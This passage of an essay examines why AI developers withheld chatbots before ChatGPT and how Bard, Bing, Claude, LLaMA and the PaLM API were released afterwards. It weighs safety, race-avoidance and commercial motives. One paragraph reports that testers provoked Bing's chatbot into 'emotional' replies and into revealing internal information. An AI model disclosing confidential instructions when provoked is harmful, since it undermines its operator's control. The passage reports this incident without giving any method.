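A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business and was supposed to ensure that the company served humanity. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was a director from 2021 to 2023 and voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. In a May 2024 interview, she said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT in advance: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

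Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner repeated this in a video deposition played to a jury in May 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Local News Matters (2026) links her remark about not knowing beforehand to "ChatGPT-4", but this is probably a mix-up, since her 2024 interview clearly refers to the November 2022 launch.

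Two other former directors supported her. Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

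None of the three is a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley had tried to remove Altman, while Zilis worked for one of Musk's companies and had four children with him. But all three agree on the central fact, which Toner had described publicly two years before the trial.

Altman's defenders reply that OpenAI saw the launch as minor. Staff called it a "low-key research preview". If the highest bet was 100,000 users and developers already had the underlying model, a chief executive might reasonably have thought the launch too small to report to the board.

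This explains the omission but does not fully excuse it. By his own account, Altman expected the chatbot to do well, overruled most of his colleagues to release it, and saw it as a way to prepare the public for GPT-4. A board responsible for overseeing the company's conduct had reason to want to know about such a decision, however many users were expected. Toner's testimony suggests that Altman's silence was not unusual, since she said she was used to the board not being informed about things.

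The directors had trouble getting accurate information about GPT-4 too. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that the committee had approved only one.

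### The stronger model that OpenAI kept back

Altman recalls that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about when Anthropic's first Claude did by Perrigo's account. OpenAI launched GPT-4 under its own name seven months later, in March 2023. Altman confirmed to Stratechery that it had first appeared that February in the new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine, so some of the public had already used it without being told.

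OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4. It took this time partly because of "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would set off a race in which developers lowered their safety standards and advanced AI arrived sooner. OpenAI stated this motive openly at the time of the release, while Anthropic only hinted at it in its explanation for withholding Claude, published the same month.

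OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce the risk, but OpenAI did not wait. It also wrote that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet announcements when people can easily use a new ability. The report does not name ChatGPT here, but the description fits it, as OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT with a tweet and a technical blog post.

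This concern is hard to square with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back partly to avoid a race, but halfway through that delay it rushed out a chatbot, at least partly because it feared that a rival would be first. Altman's argument for introducing the technology in stages is one way to reconcile the two decisions, but his original target of January would have given the public only a month or two to get used to ChatGPT before GPT-4 arrived.

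The risk of a race was probably not the only reason OpenAI delayed GPT-4. OpenAI was struggling to keep ChatGPT running that winter, and a better model would have drawn more users. "GPT-4 Technical Report" doesn't mention this problem, and OpenAI has not explained why the release moved from January to March.

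## What rivals released after ChatGPT

Anthropic's Claude was the first of the withheld chatbots to reach the public. On 3 February 2023, 65 days after ChatGPT's launch, the question-and-answer site Quora opened Poe, an app with several chatbots including Claude, to anyone with an iPhone. Within the next seven weeks, Microsoft, Meta and Google gave outsiders access to new systems, mostly through waiting lists or application forms.

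| Date in 2023 | Days after ChatGPT | System | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 65 | Claude, inside Poe | Anyone with an iPhone |
| 7 February | 69 | Microsoft's new Bing | People admitted from a waiting list |
| 24 February | 86 | Meta's LLaMA | Researchers whom Meta approved |
| 14 March | 104 | Claude, from Anthropic itself | Applicants whom Anthropic accepted |
| 14 March | 104 | Google's PaLM API | Selected developers |
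| 21 March | 111 | Google's Bard | People in the US and UK who signed up |
| 11 July | 223 | Claude 2 | Anyone in the US and UK |

### Google's "code red"

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that Google's management had declared an emergency over it. The worry was that people might eventually use a chatbot instead of Google's search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Sundar Pichai held meetings on AI strategy in December. He also asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

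A Google presentation seen by The New York Times described a fast-track procedure called "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check for fairness and ethics to approve AI products sooner. Google would also look for ways to let development teams do their own reviews and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted.

The Washington Post gave more detail in a May 2023 article, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, based on interviews with 11 current and former employees, most of them unnamed. It reported that Google had relaxed its requirements for releasing experimental AI tools to small groups and had drawn up new measures for areas such as fairness. One employee considered a list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard fairly clear and robust. Others thought the scoring was largely for show, and wanted Google to document its training data or let outside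 experts examine the model. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said the company still applied the review process it had set up in 2018.

Gabriel's statement and the employees' accounts can both be true, because a company can keep its reviews but lower the standard for passing them. The presentation is the stronger evidence that Google lowered its standard, since it came from the company and described accepting a different level of risk as well as working faster. But Google has not published its old or new thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how much its standards changed.

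### Bard

On 27 January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the public could still use LaMDA only in a limited form, through AI Test Kitchen. Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google had fired, said the company had planned a full release by the end of 2022. If he was right, ChatGPT's launch sped up an existing plan, but nobody else has confirmed his account.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and at first opened it only to "trusted testers". In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) explained that Bard ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so let Google serve more people and collect more feedback.

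Pichai's examples of uses for Bard included explaining the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. In the demo, Bard wrongly credited the telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the Solar System. Alphabet's shares fell sharply (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). At a staff meeting on 2 March, one employee called the demo "demoralizing", and another described the launch of AI products as a knee-jerk reaction. Pichai disagreed, saying that Google had worked on AI for a long time.

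Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, said at the meeting that Bard had not launched and was "not search". He described it as a companion for creative work, but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it like a search engine. In December, Pichai and Jeff Dean had cited people's trust in Google's answers as a reason for caution. Presenting Bard as a separate experiment might lower expectations without making its answers more accurate.

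Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Willison (2023), in *Google Bard is now live*, reported getting in from the waiting list within a few hours. As precautions, Bard limited the number of exchanges in a conversation, often offered more than one draft of an answer, and had a button for checking the subject on Google (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*). This time Google itself pointed out a mistake in its announcement, where Bard had given the wrong scientific name for a houseplant.

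Both the model and the safeguards had changed since Google refused a public demo of LaMDA. But the new model was smaller, and the announcements included no test results to compare with those from 2022, when more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies lacked support. There is better evidence that Google was under more pressure and accepted more risk than that its chatbot had become more reliable.

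### Bing's first ten days

Microsoft (2023) announced its new Bing search engine on 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard. Bing could search the web, summarise the results with links to its sources, and answer follow-up questions. Microsoft said only that it used a "next-generation" OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. The model was GPT-4. Microsoft (2023) later said it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release.

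Researchers and journalists soon got Bing's chatbot to become "emotional" or reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Fortune (2023) described simpler failures, such as getting the current year wrong and making mistakes in financial calculations.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft traced part of the problem to long conversations. After 15 or more questions, the company wrote, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers in the wrong tone. The company had not fully expected people to use a search engine's chatbot for entertainment.

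On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. After five exchanges, the earlier text was cleared and the user had to start again. In a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, the company said that most people found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. By 8 March, it had raised the limits to 10 exchanges per conversation and 120 a day, as Digital Trends (2023) reported.

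Microsoft had withdrawn Tay in 2016, but this time it found a fix that let it keep the service running. The episode also shows the limits of private testing, because Microsoft had worked with GPT-4 for months but decided to shorten conversations after only ten days of wider use. A limited preview was enough to expose the problem, which supports the case some Google researchers had made for letting outsiders use LaMDA, although it meant that the people who received the strange replies were acting as testers.

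### Claude's quiet arrival

Anthropic expanded access to Claude in stages. It ran a closed trial in late 2022 and then tested the chatbot with business partners, according to a TechCrunch article excerpted in beSpacific's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. One partner was Quora, whose Poe app required an invitation in December 2022. Gruber (2023) quotes a TechCrunch report that Poe included a chatbot from Anthropic and opened to anyone with an iPhone on 3 February 2023.

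On 8 February 2023, Nieman Lab's *Is the future about one all-knowing AI or many?* confirmed that Claude had just become publicly available for the first time. Poe had called it "Heron" until a few days earlier, so some of its first users may not have known that they were talking to Claude. Claude's release is usually dated to March 2023, when Anthropic began offering it under its own name.

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4. *Introducing Claude* (2023) offered access on request through a chat page and an API, to either the full model or a faster, cheaper one called Claude Instant. The company said it had tested its systems for several months with partners including Quora, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the notes and documents software maker Notion.

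At the time of the launch, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic had spent several months investing in the infrastructure for serving its models and could now meet demand. This supports Tom Brown's later recollection that Anthropic could not have served the public in 2022. Anthropic had also gained experience from its trials, and ChatGPT had made a capable chatbot less of a surprise.

It is harder to tell whether Claude itself had become safer. Anthropic quoted early customers who said it was much less likely to produce harmful output, but gave no figures and did not compare it with the version it had held back. According to Nieman Lab, the public version used Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic had described in December. Anthropic may have added the method after the summer of 2022, or the first Claude may already have used an early form of it.

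The public version of Claude could at least compete with ChatGPT. Nieman Lab summarised a comparison by Riley Goodside and Spencer Papay, who asked both chatbots for the world record for walking across the English Channel. ChatGPT gave an answer, while Claude said nobody can walk across it. Claude seemed worse at writing code and about equal at calculation and logic puzzles. The tests were informal, but they are useful evidence because they came from outside Anthropic, which had published no results for the model.

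On 11 July, Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) opened a public website to anyone in the United States and the United Kingdom. By then about a year had passed since Anthropic finished the first Claude, and the new model was considerably better than even its recent predecessor:

| Test | Claude 1.3 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice section of the US bar exam | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| HumanEval (writing Python programs) | 56.0% | 71.2% |
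| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.2% | 88.0% |

Google's withheld PaLM had set a record on GSM8K in April 2022 with a score of 58%. The companies may have tested their models differently, but the gap between PaLM and later models is large enough to show how quickly the models of 2022 were surpassed.

Anthropic also reported that Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. The company measured this with an automated test on its own collection of harmful requests, and its staff regularly checked the results by hand. This was the clearest claim of a safety improvement among the releases in these months. But Claude 1.3 was already on sale, so the comparison does not show what Anthropic had improved while it was withholding Claude.

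### LLaMA leaks

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. After the reaction to Galactica, Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan, after which anyone could download the model.

Meta trained LLaMA in much the same way as DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. The largest version was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the same number as Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters. In its paper, Meta reported that this version was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, and that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. The public thus obtained a rough equivalent of two withheld models as downloadable weights, which Meta could not take back.

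LLaMA was a new model that Meta had not previously withheld. Meta screened applicants for access, which it had not done for Galactica. This safeguard failed almost at once, because Meta could not prevent someone with the file from passing it on. Like Galactica, LLaMA was a base model, so many people could not have used the leaked copy directly as an assistant.

### A smaller PaLM and a larger DeepMind

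Pichai had said in February that Google would soon offer developers an API based on LaMDA. Google released it on 14 March as the PaLM API. Huffman and Woodward (2023), in *PaLM API & MakerSuite*, wrote that selected developers could use a model that was "efficient" in size and capabilities, and that other sizes would follow. They did not say how many parameters the model had.

Developers could adjust the safety settings to suit their applications. This applied Google's argument about PaLM, and DeepMind's about Gopher, that safety depends partly on how people use a model. On the same day, Kurian (2023) announced in *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace* that trusted testers on Google's cloud service could use models for generating text and images. He did not say whether the models included Imagen.

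By the time Google moved the API to a public preview, it had replaced the model with a successor, PaLM 2, according to Google's *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview*. The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which had set the records in 2022, is not known to have become publicly available. That Google offered access under the PaLM name is therefore weak evidence that it had come to consider the original model safe, since it may just have had cheaper models to offer.

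On 20 April, Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind. Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that building more capable AI safely required "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. He also wanted the new unit to supply products that would improve billions of people's lives.

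The merger gave DeepMind a more direct part in Google's products, though it did not itself make any model available. Eli Collins, who had co-written the announcement opening Bard to the public, joined Hassabis's leadership team as head of product. Dean, who had run Brain much like a university department, did not lead the combined unit.

### More access to models, less information about them

Google began to keep more of its research private as it prepared to open its chatbot to the public. At a meeting in February 2023, Dean told Google's research division to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting cited by The Washington Post. He explained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. His division had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

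People working on language models had faced tighter controls since the code red in December. One former researcher said getting a paper approved could take repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Many employees at the February meeting welcomed the new policy, hoping it would help Google regain its lead. Others feared that rivals would publish the same discoveries first, or that the company could quietly suppress critical work such as the paper Timnit Gebru had left over. Some researchers resigned because of the restrictions.

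The sources for this account are mostly anonymous, but other companies' behaviour makes it plausible. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4, published in March, citing both competition and safety. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, called the company's earlier openness "wrong". Anthropic did not publish the first Claude's size or training compute either. Meta, by contrast, described LLaMA's training in detail.

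In 2021, DeepMind published how it built Gopher but did not let the public use it. In 2023, most of these companies let the public use models such as GPT-4 and Bard, within usage limits, but revealed much less about how the models worked.

Using a model let researchers check things that a developer's paper might leave out. A study co-written by Stanford professor Percy Liang found that only about 70% of the citations in AI search tools like the new Bing were correct, The Washington Post reported. But Liang's team could not trace such errors to training data that the companies kept secret, and other developers had less published work to learn from.

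Google's restrictions persisted more than two years after ChatGPT's release. In April 2025, Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* carried a report, based on accounts from seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could use.

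## Safety, reputation and business as motives

Google refused for years to let the public talk freely to its chatbots, then opened Bard within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic, whose leaders have since said they feared a race, launched Claude a week before Bard. These quick releases raise the suspicion that safety was never the real reason for waiting. One way to test this is to compare what each company did with what a developer with a given motive would be expected to do once a competitor had launched.

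### What each motive predicts

A developer may hold a model back to prevent harm to other people, to avoid pushing rivals into a race, or to protect its reputation or business. The business reasons may be that a chatbot would draw people away from pages that carry advertisements, that its answers would cost more than they earn, or that the developer has no product to sell. The model may also not be ready, either because it isn't useful enough or because the developer can't run it for large numbers of people.

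| Explanation | What a rival's launch changes | What the developer should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Nothing about the model's own faults | Wait until tests show that the model has improved |
| Race avoidance | Competition has already begun | Release a model no better than the rival's |
| Reputational risk | The public gets used to errors, and having no chatbot starts to look like weakness | Release with warnings, perhaps under a separate name |
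| Business interest | Customers may leave, and the rival has proved that there is demand | Release quickly and keep running costs low |
| Unreadiness | Nothing, except that the project may get more staff and money | Release when the work is finished |

The prediction about harm has an exception for misuse that another public model already makes possible. Once anyone could make fake photographs with Stable Diffusion, Google could prevent little misuse by withholding Imagen, so a developer worried only about misuse could have released it and still been consistent. The exception doesn't cover a false answer about a medicine, which endangers whoever relies on it even if other chatbots make the same mistake.

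### Which harms the developers meant

Google and DeepMind were mainly concerned about what their models wrote. Google's public statements about Meena and LaMDA discussed bias, hateful language, misuse and false information, and DeepMind's Geoffrey Irving said Sparrow was not deployed because of its biases and other flaws. Some of these faults appeared in a small trial where Google invited authors to use a writing assistant derived from LaMDA. O'Brien reports that some found it useful for research, but that its prose was full of clichés and showed some gender bias.

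Anthropic's leaders have talked more about what other developers would do. They feared that a race would leave too little time to make later, more powerful systems safe, with catastrophic results. Improving Claude would not have removed this danger, because a polite, accurate chatbot would probably have alarmed competitors more than a bad one.

ChatGPT's launch did not make LaMDA's answers more accurate, so Google's stated reasons for caution were as strong in January 2023 as in November 2022. However, Anthropic's fear of starting a race became a much weaker reason to withhold its model, because OpenAI had already started one.

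Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Anthropic's research in 2022 partly counters this criticism, since the company had crowdworkers provoke harmful replies so that it could train its assistant to avoid them. But when its leaders later explained why they had withheld Claude, they did not mention bias or false answers.

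### The record of each developer

| Developer and models | Reasons stated at the time | Reasons stated later | Conduct after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo | None | A general call to study systems before releasing them | No public release |
| DeepMind: Sparrow | Bias and other flaws | Need for features such as citations | Discussed a private beta, but no public release |
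| Google: Meena, LaMDA | Safety, bias, misuse, accuracy | Users' trust, reputation, unreadiness | Opened Bard after 111 days, using a smaller model |
| Google: Imagen, Parti | Misuse, flawed training data, biased output | No new reason known | Offered unspecified image models to selected cloud customers |
| Anthropic: Claude | None in public | Research priorities, safety testing, fear of a race, lack of serving capacity | Claude in Poe after 65 days, own launch after 104 |

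DeepMind may have withheld its models because they were not ready or to prevent harm, but it also had little commercial reason to release them. It had no consumer chatbot business to defend, and releasing Sparrow would have brought in little income and could have embarrassed Alphabet. Irving's explanation is somewhat credible because he gave it before ChatGPT came out and the test results support it. There is no comparable statement for Gopher, Chinchilla or Flamingo, so the motive for withholding them remains a guess.

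Google's conduct is harder to explain by harm prevention alone. The company published no test results showing that Bard improved on LaMDA. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* cites a Bloomberg report that Google applied lower standards on some test scores for experimental AI products, which caused a backlash among staff. As Bard opened to the public, Sundar Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). A developer can defend a limited experiment as a way to find mistakes, but Google had rejected that argument when its own researchers made it in 2020 and 2021.

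Google released Bard with warnings, as an experiment separate from its search engine, roughly as a company worried about its reputation would. The hurried release also fits a business motive.

### Why the timing cannot settle it

Anthropic's timing is even less informative. A company that had waited only to avoid starting a race could release its chatbot once somebody else had started one. A company interested only in money would also release it then, because ChatGPT had shown that millions of people wanted a chatbot. Bayes' rule makes the problem explicit:

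odds after = odds before × P(prompt release | race avoidance) / P(prompt release | business interest)

The odds are of race avoidance against business interest, and each P is the probability of a prompt release if that motive was the true one. Suppose, for illustration, that both probabilities are 80%. The fraction is then 1, so someone who thought the two motives equally likely before seeing the release should still think so afterwards.

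Other evidence could separate the motives better:

- **Records from before 30 November 2022.** A memo or board minute that discussed a race would show that Anthropic had not invented the reason later. The nearest thing in public is Gwern Branwen's recollection of a conversation with Dario Amodei that October, which Branwen published only in 2024.
- **The quality of what the developer released.** To avoid a race, a developer should offer a model no better than its rivals' even if it has a stronger one. Branwen thought that Claude 2 was well behind GPT-4, which fits such a policy. It also fits a smaller company with nothing better to sell.
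- **The treatment of small trials.** A confidential trial costs little and puts little pressure on rivals. Refusing even that suggests a fear of leaks, bad publicity or harm to the testers.
- **Models that do not compete with the developer's own products.** If a company withholds those as well, it must have some reason besides protecting sales.

### The case that Google was protecting its advertising

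Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who left Google in 2022, rejected the idea that Google had been cautious. "They weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models," he said in May 2023, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. In his view, such companies act only when they face a real outside threat.

Google had a large search business to protect. Search brought in about 60% of Alphabet's revenue in 2022 (Kahn, 2023, *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*). A page of search results has room for several advertisements and sponsored links, while a chatbot gives one answer and leaves the user with less reason to click. Subscriptions were not an obvious substitute. In a survey of 650 Americans in May 2023, 93% said they would not pay more than $10 a month for a chatbot.

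Microsoft was in the opposite position because its search engine, Bing, had never had more than 3% of the market. The company estimated that each additional percentage point would bring in $2 billion in advertising revenue. The same technology could therefore threaten the market leader while giving a challenger an opportunity. Economists and business writers use the term "innovator's dilemma" for a successful company's hesitation to sell a new product that would take customers from its old one.

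The sequence of events supports Suleyman. Google's executives turned down a public demo of LaMDA when no competitor had a popular chatbot, and approved Bard once a competitor had one. Fox Business also reported that, according to current and former employees, executives had worried about search advertising.

Suleyman was an interested party, however. He made the remark in the week that his new company, Inflection AI, launched a chatbot called Pi in competition with Google. He has since given a more mixed account. According to ITPro, he recalled that "probably half the people" at Google were harsh sceptics of LaMDA, who said that it would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would undermine the search business. If so, some of those who resisted a launch did worry about safety, whether or not they also worried about revenue.

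Other parts of Google's record do not fit the advertising argument well. Google withheld Imagen and Parti, although people do not use image generators in place of search engines. It also published the research that rivals used to build chatbots, and restricted publication only after ChatGPT succeeded. A company trying to protect search from chatbots would have kept that research secret sooner, unless it had failed to see the threat. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice-president of search, said in the Fox Business article that the company had been demonstrating search products with LaMDA-like answers internally since early 2022. Its managers were therefore at least exploring how to change the product that earned most of its money.

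Advertising may also have slowed Google without anyone deciding to protect the ad business. Praveen Seshadri, an entrepreneur who had recently left the company, blamed its lack of urgency on a "money-printing machine called 'Ads'" that hid its other failings. Another former employee told Kahn that Google required new ideas to have such a large impact that almost none could qualify. On this account, Google had little reason to take risks on new products while advertising was so profitable, and ordinary bureaucracy slowed it further.

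### What a chatbot answer cost

Answering a question with a large language model also cost more than an ordinary search. A search engine looks up results in a prebuilt index, while a chatbot runs the whole model for every token it writes. Five days after ChatGPT launched, Sam Altman called the computing costs "eye-watering", according to Neowin's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots likely cost as much as 10 times*.

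A Reuters report of February 2023, republished as Inquirer Business' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), contains enough figures for a rough comparison. The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that each of Google's 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 had cost about a fifth of a cent. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a search:

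0.2 cents × 10 = 2 cents

The difference is 1.8 cents. If Google had paid that much extra on every search in 2022, the bill would have been

3.3 trillion × $0.018 ≈ $59 billion

which is about Alphabet's entire profit for the year. But this is an extreme case. People who search for a website's name do not need a chatbot, and by an "exchange" Hennessy may have meant a conversation with several replies. Morgan Stanley's own projection was $6 billion a year if a chatbot handled half of Google's searches with 50-word answers. Spread over 1.65 trillion searches, that is about 0.36 cents extra per answer.

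In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) estimated the cost of a ChatGPT reply from the hardware needed to produce it. They also arrived at 0.36 cents, but the agreement is a coincidence, because they assumed replies of about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words. They put Google's revenue at 1.61 cents per search and its costs at 1.06 cents, leaving a profit of 0.55 cents. An extra 0.36 cents per search would have taken about two-thirds of that.

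| Basis of the estimate (February 2023) | Extra cost per answer | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the cost of a search, for every search | 1.8 cents | $59 billion |
| Morgan Stanley: 50-word answers to half of all searches | 0.36 cents | $6 billion |
| Patel and Ahmad: a ChatGPT reply to every search | 0.36 cents | $36 billion |

Patel and Ahmad assumed about three times as many searches as Morgan Stanley did, so their revenue per search is not comparable with Morgan Stanley's cost per search. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later pointed out that Patel and Ahmad had probably assumed much longer replies than is typical, which would make their estimate too high.

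Costs also fell quickly. Hennessy thought they would be a problem for a couple of years at most. OpenAI said it had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% between December and March, according to MediaPost's *UBS Analysts Estimate Costs Of Google Bard On Search Queries*.

On these figures, cost was a good reason for Google to keep a large model out of its search engine in 2022 and to run Bard on a small one, but it does not explain why Google refused outside researchers access to LaMDA. If Google had given 10,000 testers 15 replies a day each, the trial would have cost $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year, even at the high figure of two cents per reply. Alphabet's annual revenue was nearly $283 billion. A similar trial of Chinchilla would have cost DeepMind just as little.

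### The reply from Google's executives

Google's executives said the obstacle was the quality of the answers. Hennessy told a conference in February 2023 that Google had hesitated because nobody should release a system that "either says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things", according to SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023). He added that technology companies should be more careful about their effects on civil society. Business Insider quotes him saying Google had not thought the technology was "really ready for a product yet".

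Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, gave Kahn a similar account from a less senior position. He had worked on Google's voice assistant and talked constantly about using LaMDA in it, but the company doubted that people would accept confident answers that might be false. It waited for signs that they were ready, and began to see them in the autumn of 2022. He described a change in the public's tolerance, not in the model's accuracy, and acknowledged in 2023 that hallucination was far from solved.

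Pichai denied on a podcast that he had ever declared a "code red", though he said he had asked teams to move with urgency.

Hennessy and Krawczyk were defending their company after a competitor had embarrassed it, but their reasons were not new. In January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, Google gave safety and bias as its reasons for not offering a demo of Meena. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* suggests that the AI principles Google adopted in 2018 may also explain some of the delay. There is therefore good evidence that Google had these concerns, but weaker evidence of how much they influenced its decisions once waiting put it at a disadvantage.

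### When a bad name and real harm go together

A company's reputation often suffers because it has hurt somebody, so Jeff Dean's mention of "reputational risk" at the staff meeting in December 2022 does not show that Google cared only about itself. Pichai's example was a parent asking Google how much of the painkiller Tylenol to give a child. A wrong answer could injure the child, and news of the injury would damage Google's reputation.

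Google's size affects both the risk of harm and the risk to its reputation. Kahn reports that people made 8.5 billion Google searches a day. Patel and Ahmad assumed that ChatGPT had 13 million daily users who each received 15 replies, or 195 million replies a day. If one answer in a thousand contained a serious error, ChatGPT would produce 195,000 such errors a day, and a chatbot answering every Google search would produce 8.5 million, about 44 times as many. Dean's view that Google had to be more careful than a startup is therefore also an argument about harm. This argument applies much less to a separate demo with a limited number of users than to a chatbot built into the search engine.

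Fear of embarrassment is an unreliable guide to harm in other cases. Bard's mistake about a space telescope hurt almost nobody, yet Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion within 48 hours of the first reports. Bard also called Google a monopoly and asked the government to break it up, which was awkward for the company but did not endanger users. The bias that training added to Sparrow's guesses about social groups, however, could not have been seen in a single screenshot. A company concerned only with its reputation would work hard to prevent mistakes like the telescope one and might never look for such bias.

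Concern about harm to website owners falls somewhere between a safety motive and a business one. If a chatbot summarises their pages, fewer people visit those pages. According to Fox Business, Google's executives wanted to avoid upsetting website owners and planned to include links to sources. The links would protect publishers' income and help Google avoid a quarrel with the people whose pages it needs.

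### The sceptical reading of Anthropic

A sceptic can explain Anthropic's conduct without reference to a race. On this account, the company did not launch in 2022 because it was too small to serve the public. After ChatGPT showed that there was a market, Anthropic built the servers, released Claude and later described the delay as a sacrifice. Tom Brown, one of its founders, has admitted that it lacked the infrastructure. According to the summary InfoCaptor provides with his interview, Anthropic hesitated to launch products until ChatGPT's success had shown their potential.

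The story also became more useful to Anthropic over time. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" in February 2026, and NDTV wrote that Anthropic had lost a lead in the market because of it. Such an account helps a company that sells its products partly on trust. Khlaaf has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

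The cost estimates support part of the sceptical case. Patel and Ahmad estimated that the computing for ChatGPT cost about $694,000 a day in early 2023, or $253 million a year. Anthropic announced $580 million of new investment in April 2022, enough to pay for a service on that scale for a little over two years if it had spent nothing on salaries or training new models.

But Anthropic could have served far fewer than 13 million daily users. On the same assumptions, 100,000 daily users would have cost about $5,400 a day, or $2 million a year. Claude's size is unknown, so its replies may have cost more or less than ChatGPT's, but the total would have been small compared with the $580 million Anthropic had raised. OpenAI had started GPT-3 with a private beta, and ChatGPT attracted users despite its frequent failures. The lack of servers explains why Anthropic did not launch a product for everyone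 in the summer of 2022, but not why it gave the public no access at all.

According to Brown, doubts about launching were also part of the reason Anthropic lacked the servers, but those doubts may not have been about a race.

How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on what it gave up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to follow through. Anthropic announced no decision to wait in 2022, so it would have faced no public penalty for changing its mind that autumn. It did give up the chance to be first with a limited service, along with some publicity, customers and feedback. It could not have known that it was also giving up a success like ChatGPT's, which surprised even OpenAI. "Very commercially expensive" therefore fits the outcome of the decision better than the risk Anthropic knowingly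 took.

The sceptical reading is right that Anthropic could have managed only a limited launch and that the company has an interest in saying it chose to wait, but the reading is less convincing as a complete explanation. Anthropic was already saying in March 2023 that it had chosen to wait, and if Branwen remembers correctly, its policy of letting others go first predates ChatGPT's success. Most likely, Anthropic's reluctance to launch and its limited capacity to do so reinforced each other, and fear of a race was one of several doubts it had about whether to have a product at all.

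## What withholding achieved and what it cost

In February 2026, Dario Amodei said on a podcast that because of Anthropic's delay, "the world probably gained a few months" and Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" (*People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei*, transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). The release dates allow a rough check of the time gained, but what Anthropic lost is harder to estimate.

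### How much time one developer can buy

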